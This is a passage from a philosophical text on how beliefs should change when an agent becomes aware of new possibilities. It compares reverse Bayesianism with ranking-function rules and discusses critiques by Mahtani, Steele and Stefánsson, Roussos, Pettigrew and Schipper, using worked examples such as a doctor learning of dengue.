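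The doctor then discovers that the laboratory can also report dengue. Neither bet pays anything in that case, so by awareness consistency the doctor must still be indifferent. This is possible only if flu is still three times as probable as malaria. If dengue now has a probability of 0.2, for example, the other three must shrink in proportion, to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08. In general, if P is the old probability function and P⁺ the new one, then for any old states w and v with positive probability,

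P⁺(w) / P⁺(v) = P(w) / P(v).

A similar axiom, projection consistency, covers the discovery of a new action. This discovery splits each old state into a set of finer states, and the axiom requires the ratios among these sets to match the ratios among the old states.

Karni and Vierø originally included another axiom, under which a discovery does not change how the agent ranks lotteries over familiar outcomes. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) drop this axiom for the discovery of new outcomes because Dominiak and Tserenjigmid had shown that it was redundant. For new outcomes, awareness consistency is therefore the only axiom connecting the agent's earlier beliefs to its later ones. Anyone who thinks that hearing of dengue should make malaria more plausible relative to flu will reject awareness consistency.

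Reverse Bayesianism does not determine the probability of 0.2 for dengue. Karni and Vierø reply that standard Bayesian theory doesn't determine the agent's probabilities before any evidence arrives either. In both theories, one has to infer these probabilities from the agent's choices. This answers the charge that reverse Bayesianism is unusually incomplete, but it doesn't help a doctor who has just heard of dengue decide how seriously to take it.

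### From ratios to differences

Karni and Vierø state their rule for probabilities. To adapt it to ranks, we can replace ratios with differences, as in the other parallels between the two systems. Let κ be the old ranking on the old set of possibilities W, and κ⁺ the new ranking on the enlarged set W⁺. When the old possibilities survive intact, the condition is that for any w and v in W with finite ranks,

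κ⁺(w) − κ⁺(v) = κ(w) − κ(v).

All the old ranks must therefore change by the same amount c:

κ⁺(w) = κ(w) + c.

Some old possibility had rank 0 and ranks cannot be negative, so c is at least 0. It is also the new rank of W, which used to be the necessary proposition and may now be false. Supposing that one of the old possibilities is actual brings back the old ranking, because for any set A of old possibilities,

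κ⁺(A|W) = κ⁺(A) − κ⁺(W) = (κ(A) + c) − c = κ(A).

The word "reverse" applies because an agent that adds dengue to the possibilities it considers, and later becomes certain that the patient doesn't have it, returns to its original ranking.

Deriving the condition from beliefs, as Karni and Vierø derive theirs from bets, takes more than the obvious counterpart of awareness consistency. Under this counterpart, an agent that supposes any set of old possibilities believes the same things as before, but this preserves only the order of the possibilities. The doctor's six ranks are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and changing the 6 to a 5 would not affect any belief the doctor holds on a single supposition. To fix the distances as well, the agent's beliefs must also stay the same after repeated contractions, which Hild and Spohn use to measure ranks. Even then, the model needs enough propositions to compare,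 and the agent has to keep using the same unit.

### Splitting a possibility

In refinement, the parts of the old possibilities make up the whole of the new space. At least one of them must have rank 0, so c must be 0. If w splits into w₁, w₂ and so on, the rule becomes

min{κ⁺(w₁), κ⁺(w₂), …} = κ(w).

When a possibility is split into parts, the lowest rank among the parts must equal the old rank of the whole. For example, flu without a rash has rank 1. If the doctor learns of two strains of flu, this possibility can split into strains with ranks 1 and 1, or 1 and 4. Ranks of 2 and 3 would make it less plausible than before, and ranks of 0 and 1 would make it more plausible.

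The addition rule for ranks gives another way to write this. If x is one of the new details, then

κ⁺(w and x) = κ(w) + κ⁺(x|w).

The doctor therefore has to rank the new details within each old possibility. Each ranking must give at least one detail rank 0, but there are no other constraints. This choice can even give the doctor a new belief. If a cold without a rash splits into two kinds with ranks 0 and 2, the doctor believes that the patient has the kind ranked 0, despite having learned only that there are two kinds. The doctor would need information about which kind is more common to justify that belief.

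Huber (2013), in *Belief Revision II*, distinguishes conceptual information from factual information, which concerns propositions the agent can already represent. For example, someone who knows only red and white wine gains conceptual information by learning that some wines are barriques, which are aged in small oak barrels. Huber refers to a 2009 sketch of how a ranking should respond. Huber (2015), in *How to Learn Concepts, Consequences, and Conditionals*, models conceptual learning along with logical learning, in which the agent discovers what follows from what, and learning from conditionals that do not express propositions. Huber (2021), the first volume of *Belief and Counterfactuals*, offers solutions to the same three problems.

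In the 2009 sketch, every old proposition has a counterpart in the finer space. The counterpart of "red", for example, contains both red barriques and other red wines. The agent, Sophia, gives each counterpart the old proposition's rank, because she has learned nothing about the bottle in front of her. She has no opinion about the new distinction, so she gives rank 0 to every proposition about it except the contradiction. Suppose she believes with firmness 2 that the wine is red. Red wines then have rank 0 and white wines have rank 2, whether or not they are barriques, so she still believes that the wine is red and has no opinion about whether it is a barrique.

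Sophia can be neutral only within each old possibility w, by setting κ⁺(x|w) to 0 for every new detail x. The sketch describes this neutrality as giving every contingent new proposition the same rank as its negation, which is too strong if taken literally. "Barrique" and "not barrique" do both have rank 0. But "a white barrique" is also a new proposition, and its rank is at least 2 because it entails "white", while its negation has rank 0.

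Probabilities can be neutral between two parts, since Sophia could split each old probability in half. With more than two parts, equal probabilities are not neutral between a part and its negation. For example, giving each face of a die a probability of one sixth makes "more than one" five times as probable as "one". If every face has rank 0, both propositions have rank 0, and so does any other proposition that is true of at least one face.

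For the same reason, when a possibility is divided into equal parts, each part keeps the rank of the whole. Suppose the doctor, whose probabilities are 0.6 for a cold, 0.3 for flu and 0.1 for malaria, learns that flu has ten equally common strains. Each strain has a probability of 0.03, so malaria is now more probable than any single strain, although flu as a whole still has a probability of 0.3. A doctor who compared the probabilities of single possibilities would put malaria ahead of every strain, merely for having described flu in more detail. In the ranking, each strain has rank 1 without a rash and 2 with one, so every strain stays ahead of malaria, as it would if there were a thousand strains.

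The drawback is that a feature's rank does not depend on how many parts have it. If nine of the ten strains were severe and one was mild, "severe flu" and "mild flu" would both have rank 1. A doctor who wants the count to matter has to give the mild strain a higher rank.

The parts also get equal ranks if the doctor disbelieves nothing more firmly than the old ranks require. Each part of w entails w, so it cannot have a lower rank than w. The lowest rank the doctor can give each part is therefore κ(w). Huber proves a related result for countable languages, in which a single sentence may not pick out a possibility. Many rankings of finer propositions can be compatible with the sentences' ranks, and some of them differ on which of two propositions is more plausible. But exactly one ranking gives the possibilities the lowest ranks compatible with those of the sentences.

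### Adding a possibility

In expansion, the old possibilities no longer fill the space, so c need not be 0. If d is the lowest rank among the new possibilities, the only constraint is

min{c, d} = 0.

The best old possibility, the best new one, or both must have rank 0. The table shows an example of each case. In all three, dengue is two ranks more plausible with a rash than without.

| | Original | Dengue disbelieved (c = 0, d = 3) | Dengue left open (c = 0, d = 0) | Dengue believed (c = 2, d = 0) |
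|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, no rash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Flu, no rash | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Malaria, no rash | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Dengue, no rash | – | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, rash | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Flu, rash | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Malaria, rash | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Dengue, rash | – | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If the doctor disbelieves dengue, the doctor keeps all the old beliefs. A cold without a rash is still the only possibility at rank 0, so the doctor believes whatever is true in it. But some of these beliefs become less firm. If a proposition A is false in some of the new possibilities, the rank of its negation is now the lower of its old rank and the rank of the lowest-ranked new possibility in which A is false. The doctor was certain of "a cold, flu or malaria" before, and now believes it with firmness 3.

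Later revisions can also turn out differently. Suppose the doctor accepts a rash with firmness 3 and then learns that the patient does not have flu. In the original table, the doctor then believed the patient had a cold with a rash. With dengue added, a cold with a rash and dengue with a rash tie at rank 0, so the doctor is undecided between them.

If the doctor leaves dengue open, a cold without a rash and dengue with a rash are both at rank 0, so the doctor no longer believes either that the patient has a cold or that there is no rash. The doctor still believes that the patient has neither flu nor malaria, because this is true in both rank-0 possibilities.

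The 2009 sketch recommends giving rosé rank 0 when Sophia learns about it and leaving the ranks of red and white unchanged. With probabilities, red and white could both keep their old values only if rosé had probability zero. But if Sophia believed that the bottle was red, the new ranking makes her stop believing it as soon as she hears that rosé exists. Similarly, a doctor who followed this policy while reading a medical dictionary would soon lose her beliefs about what was wrong with a patient, because every disease new to her would get rank 0.

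Rank 0 is neutral when an agent splits a possibility, because the parts share the rank of the whole. When the agent adds a possibility, rank 0 makes it as plausible as the most plausible of the old ones, and the agent needs a reason for that just as it would for rank 3. Sophia may have a reason if the wine list suggests that rosé is about as common as red. The doctor has read that dengue is rare locally, and so has no reason to give it rank 0.

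If the doctor believes the patient has dengue, every old possibility has rank 2 or more, so the doctor disbelieves all three original diagnoses. The old possibilities keep their order, and if a test then ruled out dengue for certain, the original table would return.

A doctor can reach the same ranking by adding dengue at 3 and 5 and then accepting it with firmness 2. More generally, any extension with c above 0 is equivalent to one with c = 0 followed by Spohn's rule. The doctor can therefore start with c = 0 and let the evidence raise the old ranks, as the positive test raised them all by 4 in the four-step example. This shows how much of the doctor's confidence in dengue comes from the test.

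### Which old propositions stay fixed

"Carry over the old ranks" is ambiguous. In the original table, "malaria" and "neither a cold nor flu" were the same proposition, with rank 4. Once the doctor adds dengue at ranks 3 and 5, they become different propositions. Malaria still has rank 4, but "neither a cold nor flu" is also true of a patient with dengue, so its rank falls to min{4, 3} = 3.

| | Original rank | Rank with dengue added |
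|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 4 | 4 |
| Neither a cold nor flu | 4 | 3 |
| Flu or malaria | 1 | 1 |
| Not a cold | 1 | 1 |
| None of the three | ∞ | 3 |

The procedure keeps the rank of each old set of possibilities, but some of the doctor's sentences now describe larger sets.

An extension that treats dengue as possible cannot keep the ranks of all the old sentences. If the doctor keeps "neither a cold nor flu" at 4, she cannot give dengue a rank below 4. Keeping "none of the three" at ∞ would rule dengue out altogether. It seems natural to hold the rank of "malaria" fixed and let the ranks of the negative descriptions change, since the doctor had considered malaria but not what else "neither a cold nor flu" might cover.

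But this depends on the doctor's vocabulary. Imagine a colleague with the same six ranks who calls the third diagnosis "tropical fever" and knows of no tropical fever except malaria. When the colleague hears of dengue, which is also a tropical fever, it refines a possibility the colleague already had. Tropical fever with a rash must keep its rank of 4, so dengue with a rash cannot have a rank below 4, whereas the doctor who said "malaria" could give it rank 3.

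This difference can affect what they believe. Suppose the colleague gives both tropical fevers rank 4 with a rash and 6 without. Both then accept a rash with firmness 3 and learn that the patient does not have flu. Although they began with the same numbers and made the same discovery, the doctor is undecided between a cold and dengue, while the colleague believes that the patient has a cold.

The ranks alone are not enough to determine who is right, because they do not record why malaria had rank 4. If the reason was a blood count that made malaria in particular unlikely, it has little bearing on dengue. If the reason was that the patient had never left a cold country, dengue is less plausible too, and the colleague's limit makes sense.

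Karni and Vierø's method still has this dependence, because its old states are those that involve only familiar actions and outcomes, and someone has to decide what counts as a single outcome. If the laboratory reports "tropical fever" and the doctor later learns to distinguish two kinds, the ratios that must stay the same differ from those that must stay the same when "dengue" is added as a new outcome alongside "malaria".

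### Reopening and closing old possibilities

Some discoveries show only that a familiar action can have a familiar outcome that the agent thought it could not have. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but did not think the bowls could contribute to it, so in the model they gave zero probability to the state in which they did.

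Conditioning cannot raise a state's probability from zero, so Karni and Vierø assign probability to the newly possible state by scaling down the probabilities of the others by the same factor, which preserves their ratios. They derive this rule from a consistency requirement applied to states the agent could already describe.

The counterpart for ranks would help the less cautious doctor who had given malaria rank ∞. After a positive malaria test, the doctor could treat malaria as a new possibility and give it finite ranks, such as 4 with a rash and 6 without. The differences in rank among the cold and flu possibilities would stay the same. The doctor could then accept the test result in the usual way. This goes beyond Spohn's rule, and the doctor has to find out again how malaria relates to a rash, just as with dengue.

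A discovery can also rule out an old possibility. In an example from Karni and colleagues, an injured athlete is deciding whether to take a painkiller. The athlete thinks the drug gives a 50 per cent chance of competing next month, and that otherwise competing will have to wait until next year. The athlete then learns that the drug is highly addictive. Anyone who takes it will need rehabilitation, which prevents competing next month, and may never compete again. The discovery adds a new outcome and eliminates the state in which the drug works as hoped.

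The original axiom does not allow for this, because it requires the athlete to rank bets as before even when they differ only in the eliminated state. Karni and colleagues therefore limit it to bets that differ only in states the agent considers possible both before and after the discovery. The probability ratios among these states stay the same. In the athlete's case, only one of the two original states remains possible, so the rule has no ratio to preserve.

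With ranks, the differences between the surviving possibilities would stay the same, and the eliminated ones would go to ∞. The constant c can then be negative, because the possibility that had rank 0 may be eliminated. Suppose the doctor hears of dengue and at the same time learns for certain that the patient does not have a cold. The most plausible surviving old possibility is flu without a rash, at rank 1. If the doctor still disbelieves dengue, all four surviving ranks fall by 1, and the doctor believes that the patient has flu.

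Karni and colleagues compare this single step with first adding the new states and then conditioning on the evidence that eliminates old ones. Both procedures can lead to the same final beliefs, but they differ if the agent has to act after adding the states and before conditioning. An athlete who knows that the drug might end a career, but has not yet realised that it rules out competing next month, might still take it.

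The doctor's four steps include a similar interval. After adding dengue at 3 and 5, the doctor still believes that the patient has a cold and might send the patient home. If the doctor read about dengue on Monday and received the test result on Tuesday, the doctor actually held this intermediate ranking on Monday night. If a single laboratory report both introduced the disease and gave the result, the doctor may never have held the intermediate ranking, which then serves only to work out the final one.

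## When the old ranks should change as well

The conservative rule keeps the distances among the old possibilities fixed and lets the agent choose ranks only for the new ones. Its critics argue that a discovery can give an agent good reason to change how the old possibilities compare.

### A singer and a coin

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, describes two cases that have the same form but call for different responses.

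You are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so you also give 0.5 to "a tenant is singing". Then you realize the flat might have another tenant.

Reverse Bayesianism, the conservative rule for probabilities, preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two old propositions. "Bob" and "a tenant" were equally probable, so they must stay equal, which leaves the other tenant with a probability of zero. Limiting the rule to propositions that exclude each other does not help. "The landlord" excludes both "Bob" and "a tenant", so each of them must stay as probable as "the landlord", and the other tenant's probability is still zero. A more sensible response is to lower the landlord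 and Bob equally, to 0.4 each for example, and give the other tenant 0.2, which raises "a tenant" to 0.6.

In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You think the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads, tails and "the lion lands face up" a probability of 0.5 each. You then discover that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If you responded as you did in the flat, heads and the lion would fall to 0.4 each and Stonehenge would get 0.2. Tails would then rise to 0.6 just because you learned of another design, even though the coin is fair. Heads and tails should stay at 0.5, and Stonehenge should take its share from the lion.

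The flat and coin cases have the same old probabilities and logical relations, but the agent should preserve the ratio of the probabilities of landlord and Bob in the first and of heads and tails in the second. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on reverse Bayesianism could give the right answer in both cases.

With ranks, the original numbers cause no trouble. The landlord, Bob and "a tenant" all have rank 0 and can keep that rank whatever rank the other tenant gets, because "a tenant" has the rank of its more plausible member. The problem returns when the ranks are unequal. Suppose Bob usually sleeps late, so you give him rank 2, and the coin is heavily weighted towards heads, so you give tails rank 2. You then learn that another tenant sings in the shower most mornings, and that nearly all coins of this kind show Stonehenge.

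| | Rank before | Sensible rank after |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord is singing | 0 | 0 |
| Bob is singing | 2 | 2 |
| A tenant is singing | 2 | 0 |
| The coin lands heads | 0 | 0 |
| The lion lands face up | 2 | 4 |
| The coin lands tails | 2 | 2 |

The other tenant enters at rank 0, and Bob keeps his rank while "a tenant" falls. Stonehenge enters at rank 2, and tails keeps its rank while the lion rises. A rule that uses only the old ranks has to treat the two cases alike, so it gives the wrong result in at least one of them.

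Ranks make the mistake easier to correct. If you hold both "Bob" and "a tenant" at 2, the other tenant can still have rank 2, and later evidence can lower that rank to 0. Under reverse Bayesianism, the other tenant would start with a probability of zero, which conditioning cannot raise.

Mahtani's own explanation is that the numbers leave out part of your state of mind. Suppose you run the kitchen tap, the shower goes cold, and the singer shouts that he and Bob are tenants and have rights. If this is your first visit and the place looks like shared housing, you will be mildly surprised. If Bob and the landlord are close friends whose small flat you know well, you will be astonished. You had not thought of another tenant in either case, yet your reactions differ, which is hard to explain if you had no attitude at all towards that possibility.

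Mahtani argues that people have dispositions towards propositions they are not consciously considering, such as a disposition to bet a certain way if someone raised the matter. If these dispositions count as probabilities, ordinary conditioning can explain why hearing an unfamiliar voice makes it more probable that a tenant is singing, while seeing a different coin with Stonehenge on it does not make tails more probable.

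This account works well for possibilities that someone has forgotten or overlooked. A doctor who studied dengue years ago may already be disposed to treat it as rare before she remembers it. Mahtani does not try to extend the account to radically new concepts, and admits that conditioning cannot explain why people sometimes change their minds when a possibility simply occurs to them.

### Discoveries that bear on old questions

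Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give counterexamples of a different sort, in which the new idea is relevant to a question the agent was already asking:

- Nineteenth-century physicists could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. Once they knew of special relativity and accepted it, they became more confident that it does not.
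- You see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your birthday party. An affair now seems less likely compared with a warm friendship.
- You are wondering whether the local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. You realise that the language might be easy or difficult. The owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, and because you associate easy language with thrillers, you become more confident that the film is a thriller.

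The party example is compatible with the conservative rule for ranks. Suppose that after seeing the visit you give an affair rank 0 and a warm friendship rank 2. You then add a new possibility, warm friends planning a party, at rank 0. The rank of "they are warm friends" falls from 2 to 0, but the possibility you had already considered, warm friends meeting for no special reason, stays at 2. The same thing happened to "neither a cold nor flu" when the doctor added dengue. You can treat relativity the same way, by adding "the speed is constant because special relativity is true" and leaving the older ways for it to be constant as implausible as they were.

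The film example is harder to accommodate because the discovery is a refinement. Every film the cinema might show was already a thriller or a comedy, and the discovery only splits these possibilities. Leaving out French and German, suppose you start with a comedy at rank 0 and a thriller at rank 1. The conservative rule requires the most plausible kind of comedy to stay at 0 and the most plausible kind of thriller to stay at 1, so you must keep believing that the film is a comedy even though you have good reason to change your mind.

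A defender could treat the change as two steps, a conservative refinement followed by ordinary learning. In the table, you first split the possibilities and then apply Spohn's rule to "the language is easy" with firmness 3.

| | Before | After the split | After accepting "easy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy, difficult language | 0 (any comedy) | 0 | 3 |
| Comedy, easy language | – | 2 | 1 |
| Thriller, difficult language | 1 (any thriller) | 4 | 7 |
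| Thriller, easy language | – | 1 | 0 |

You end up believing that the film is a thriller, and the first step obeyed the rule. Steele and Stefánsson reject this kind of reconstruction because nothing seems to prompt the change in the second step. Their objection is a little too quick, since what you already knew about the owner gives you a reason to accept "easy". You could not use this knowledge while your model had no proposition about language difficulty, just as the doctor's negative tests could not support dengue until dengue was in the table.

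But the reconstruction has two other weaknesses. First, in the middle column you believe that the film is a difficult comedy, which you never actually believed. Second, the method succeeds too easily. An agent can turn any finite ranking into any other by applying Spohn's rule to single possibilities, so if a second step is always available, no example could count against the conservative rule. The two steps are useful for working out a result, as they were for dengue, but they do not show that the agent should have kept the old ranks.

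Steele and Stefánsson also consider the objection that the film example shows only sloppy reasoning, since someone who knew about the owner should have expected a simple film, and hence a thriller, all along. They reply that you had most of what you needed for the inference, but lacked the idea that a film can be simple in its language.

### When the old space is replaced

Steele and Stefánsson argue that awareness growth replaces the old set of possibilities with a new one. In their model, a possibility is an assignment of "true" or "false" to basic propositions, so when the list of these propositions grows, every possibility becomes a different assignment, even if its description stays the same. The agent also understands the old propositions differently, because they are now related to new ones. In ordinary learning, one can separate the beliefs that the evidence affects directly from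 those it leaves alone. Steele and Stefánsson find no such boundary when awareness grows, and conclude that no general notion of conservative change applies to these cases.

They test this against a weaker rule, Awareness Rigidity, which might have survived the failure of reverse Bayesianism. Let T* be the smallest proposition in the new space that corresponds to the whole of the old one. The rule is

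P⁺(A | T*) = P(A)

for every old proposition A. The extended ranking obeyed the counterpart of this rule when supposing "a cold, flu or malaria" brought back the doctor's original table. In a refinement, T* is the whole new space, so the rule forbids any change in the old probabilities, and the film is a counterexample to it. For expansions, they leave open whether someone could rationally violate it.

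Replacing the space does not by itself explain why opinions should change. If the doctor starts recording whether patients are left-handed, every possibility becomes a different assignment, but nobody would expect a cold to become less plausible relative to flu. The film example differs because language difficulty is relevant to whether the film is a thriller.

Steele and Stefánsson accept that ratios stay the same when the discovery is irrelevant to the two propositions in question. Mahtani quotes a formal version of this condition from an earlier draft of theirs. Let N be the proposition that at least one of the new basic propositions is true. The growth in awareness is evidentially irrelevant to A versus B if N excludes both A and B, or if

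P⁺(A | N) / P⁺(B | N) = P(A) / P(B).

When the doctor adds dengue, N excludes both a cold and flu, so their ratio stays the same. This restricted principle also gives a good answer in the flat example, where it fixes the ratio of landlord to Bob but not that of landlord to "a tenant". It fails in the coin example because Stonehenge excludes both heads and the lion, so the principle wrongly fixes their ratio and makes tails more probable than heads.

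The restriction also gives no guidance about the film. The new basic propositions are "easy" and "difficult", and one of them must be true, so N is true in every possibility. Conditioning on N therefore changes nothing, and the test becomes circular, because the ratio should stay the same only if it does stay the same. The agent has to judge relevance by thinking about owners, languages and thrillers instead.

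### Matching propositions first

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies to Mahtani by dividing awareness growth into two stages. In the first, awareness revision, the agent settles how to distinguish the propositions in its new state and which of them to identify with propositions in the old state. In the second, it extends its beliefs, and a version of reverse Bayesianism can take these matches as its input. The model does not determine how to match propositions, but Roussos proposes that agents do so conservatively, keeping any earlier reasoning about the structure of their possibilities that the discovery does not affect.

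This would help with the coin, where you gave heads and tails equal probability because the coin is fair and has two sides. The engraving played no part in that reasoning, so the old possibility "tails, showing a lion" should match the new proposition "tails", whatever the design. In the flat example, you set your probabilities by listing the people who might be singing. The discovery adds a person to the list, so the old possibility should match "Bob" and not "a tenant". The conservative rule then preserves the right ratio in each case.

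The same question arises for the doctor who said "malaria" and the colleague who said "tropical fever". In their case, the right match depends on why they found that diagnosis implausible, so matching still requires judgment, though it shows where that judgment is needed.

Matching handles both of Mahtani's counterexamples. It can also handle the party and relativity counterexamples, if the agent matches "warm friends" to "warm friends meeting for no special reason". Steele and Stefánsson consider a similar reply, that the sentence picks out a different proposition after the discovery, and call it ad hoc because the agent would not naturally understand the words that way. This objection is weaker against a rule for ranks that applies to possibilities, since "warm friends" can keep its ordinary meaning while more possibilities make it true.

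A better way of matching propositions would not help with the film. "Thriller" and "comedy" each correspond to the same proposition before and after the discovery, so there is no mistake about identity to correct, yet their relative plausibility changes. Roussos presents the theory as partial, and cases like this need something more than matching.

### Do the arguments for conditioning carry over?

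The arguments for the ordinary rule for learning might settle what the agent should do. Under that rule, conditionalization, someone who learns E should adopt their old probabilities conditional on E. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew examines what six arguments for conditionalization imply when awareness grows without new evidence. The arguments come in pairs, each with a practical version about making good choices and an epistemic version about having accurate beliefs.

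Peter Brown's argument and its epistemic counterpart by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace are about plans for responding to evidence. Before any evidence arrives, the agent chooses a response to each piece it might receive, and the plan to condition has the highest expected value by the agent's current probabilities. But a doctor who hasn't thought of dengue cannot plan how to respond to hearing of it. Pettigrew avoids this problem by treating plans as dispositions, or as a way to judge what the doctor actually does.

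A worse problem is that one can calculate a plan's expected value only if each possibility determines which discovery the agent will make. The doctor's six possibilities concern diagnoses and rashes, not what the doctor will read tomorrow, so the argument does not constrain the response. One could do the calculation on the doctor's behalf, using probabilities that extend the old ones to cover future discoveries, and it would show that the doctor should keep every old probability. Pettigrew objects that this begs the question, because it assumes the old probabilities are still the right standpoint.

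David Lewis's argument, for which R. A. Briggs and Pettigrew supplied an epistemic version, also concerns plans. Its key step is that your present probabilities should be a weighted average of those you might later adopt, since otherwise you would accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. This applies directly to awareness growth, but it rules out very little. Suppose you give probability ½ to your friend Jan being on the left and ½ to Jan being on the right. You plan to lower "left" to 5/12 if you discover that the left divides into socialists and communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if you discover that the right divides into social and fiscal conservatives. The plan makes no sense, but 5/12 and 7/12 average to ½, so it meets the requirement. Some imaginary alternative can balance almost any change, so the requirement places no limit on what you actually do.

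Dmitri Gallow defends conditioning without appealing to plans. After learning E, the agent no longer cares how accurate its beliefs would be where E is false. If it uses its old probabilities to compare new ones by this revised standard, conditioning scores best. When the agent refines its possibilities, it rules nothing out, so the standard does not change and the old probabilities score best. When it expands the space, the old possibilities no longer cover everything that might be true, so the agent cannot use its old probabilities to calculate expected values. A practical version of the argument has the same results.

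| Arguments | After a refinement | After an expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Brown; Greaves and Wallace | No constraint | No constraint |
| Lewis; Briggs and Pettigrew | A constraint on plans, but not on actual changes | A constraint on plans, but not on actual changes |
| Gallow, and the practical version | Keep all the old probabilities | No constraint |

The only substantial result is that an agent who refines its possibilities should keep its old probabilities, and Pettigrew thinks this is too strict. Suppose you give ⅓ each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative, because you know nothing about how common these views are. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give each of the four positions ¼, as you would have if you had known about them from the start, and the probability that Jan is a liberal would rise to ½. This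 case isn't a problem for ranks, since all three positions would have rank 0 before the discovery and all four would have rank 0 after it.

Pettigrew responds that Gallow's argument works only while the old probabilities keep what he calls their normative authority. If the evidence permits more than one set of probabilities, the agent's own set is special only because the agent sees the world through it. Discovering a new possibility can end that authority, typically because the agent realises that if it had known of the possibility at the outset, it would have started from different probabilities and would hold different ones now. Ordinary evidence does this less often because people have usually considered in advance that they might receive it.

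Becoming aware of a new possibility usually upsets only the opinions related to it. Discovering that Jan might be a leftist can upset your opinions about Jan's politics, but not about how many white rhinos are left. Hearing for the first time that the external world might be an illusion, however, could upset nearly all your opinions.

In an expansion, the agent must change some of its old probabilities. Suppose you give probability ⅓ each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. You would then pay £1 for a bet on each position that returns £3 if Jan holds it. With all three bets, you break even if Jan holds one of these positions but lose £3 if Jan is a leftist, and you can never gain. Once you are aware of leftists, you can see that these probabilities are flawed.

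Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains our response to awareness growth much less often and less strictly than our response to evidence. The same seems true of ranks. Huber's consistency argument supports the rules for revising ranks, but it doesn't settle how to rank the enlarged space, because any ranking of that space gives the doctor beliefs that are consistent and closed under logical consequence. Pettigrew also treats when old opinions lose their authority as a psychological question with no norms of its own. One doctor who hears of dengue could therefore keep the old probabilities of familiar diseases while another starts again, without either being irrational.

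### Revising awareness and belief together

In *Awareness and AGM Belief Revision*, Schipper proposes formal conditions for both kinds of change. The framework uses a lattice of state spaces and a central conditional possibility correspondence, which maps a state ω and an event E to the set Π(ω, E) of states the agent considers possible at ω, conditional on E. These states must all lie in a single space that can express E, so conditioning on an unfamiliar event makes the agent aware of it. The set Π(ω) contains the states the agent considers possible at ω before conditioning.

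Several conditions on this set correspond to AGM postulates. They apply whenever E is not a contradiction.

| AGM postulate | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Π(ω, E) ⊆ E | The agent considers only states in which E is true. |
| Inclusion | If the agent is aware of E, then Π(ω) ∩ E ⊆ Π(ω, E) | States that were already possible and in which E is true stay possible. |
| Preservation | If Π(ω) ∩ E ≠ ∅, then Π(ω, E) ⊆ Π(ω) ∩ E | If E was already possible, no other states become possible. |
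| Consistency | Π(ω, E) ≠ ∅ | The agent always considers some state possible. |

Two more conditions correspond to Superexpansion and Subexpansion. If the lattice contains only one space, the whole system is equivalent to a semantics for AGM theory that Giacomo Bonanno published in 2025. But Inclusion and Preservation do not constrain revision when the agent has never heard of E, so they do not determine which old beliefs the agent keeps after discovering it.

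Schipper adds further conditions for this using the tautology "E or not E", which can make someone aware of E. Elaborating a state means filling in the new details in every possible way.

- **AR1:** Π(ω, E or not E) contains all elaborations of every state v in the agent's old space for which Π(v) = Π(ω).
- **AR1K:** Π(ω, E or not E) contains all elaborations of the states in Π(ω).
- **AR2:** Learning that E is true makes the agent aware of exactly as much as hearing "E or not E".
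- **AR3:** Hearing the contradiction "E and not E" has the same effect as hearing "E or not E".

In AR1 and AR1K, the set contains nothing else. AR1K is a non-numerical form of the conservative rule. Under AR1K, the agent fills in new details in the states it already considered possible and reopens none of the others. Under AR1, the agent also reopens any state in which it would have had its current beliefs, even if they would have been false there.

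Schipper illustrates the difference with an agent who believes that anyone with chest pain has artery disease and then hears of an invented disease, cuppacupitis.

| Actual state | What she considers possible before | What she considers possible after hearing of cuppacupitis |
|---|---|---|
| Pain, artery disease | Pain with artery disease | Pain with either disease, both or neither |
| Pain, no artery disease | Pain with artery disease | Pain with either disease, both or neither |
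| No pain, artery disease | No pain, with or without artery disease | No pain, with either disease, both or neither |
| No pain, no artery disease | No pain, with or without artery disease | No pain, with either disease, both or neither |

Suppose she has chest pain. She would believe she had artery disease whether or not she did, so AR1 elaborates both of these states, each with and without cuppacupitis. She now considers four states possible, and in two of them she does not have artery disease. Just hearing the name of a new disease has made her drop a belief about a familiar one. She also considers it possible that neither disease is causing her pain, presumably because she has seen how hasty her earlier conclusion was. Under AR1K, she would consider only two states possible, both with artery disease.

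This cannot happen when the agent's attitudes are knowledge. Whatever an agent knows is true, so the actual state is among those the agent considers possible. Take any state v in which the agent would have the same attitudes as at ω, so that Π(v) = Π(ω). If those attitudes are knowledge, v belongs to Π(v), and therefore to Π(ω). AR1 then reopens no state that the agent had excluded, so it is equivalent to AR1K. The woman with chest pain believed that she had artery disease but did not know it, because she would have believed it even in the state where she had pain without the disease.

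Schipper infers that reverse Bayesianism assumes a strong commitment to the old beliefs, as if they were knowledge, even though the agent has just learned that they rested on an incomplete list of possibilities. Pettigrew identifies the same weakness, but AR1 specifies which states the agent should reopen.

However, AR1 reopens too many possibilities. It does not depend on what the new event is about, so the agent would also stop believing that she has artery disease if someone told her about rosé wine. As written, it also applies to events she was already aware of, and would make her reopen the possibility of pain without artery disease before she discovered anything. The example works only if AR1 is limited to cases where awareness grows, and a sensible rule would also require the discovery to be relevant. The framework also records only which states are possible, so it cannot represent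 an agent who still believes she has artery disease, but less firmly, after hearing of cuppacupitis.

### Checking before keeping the old ranks

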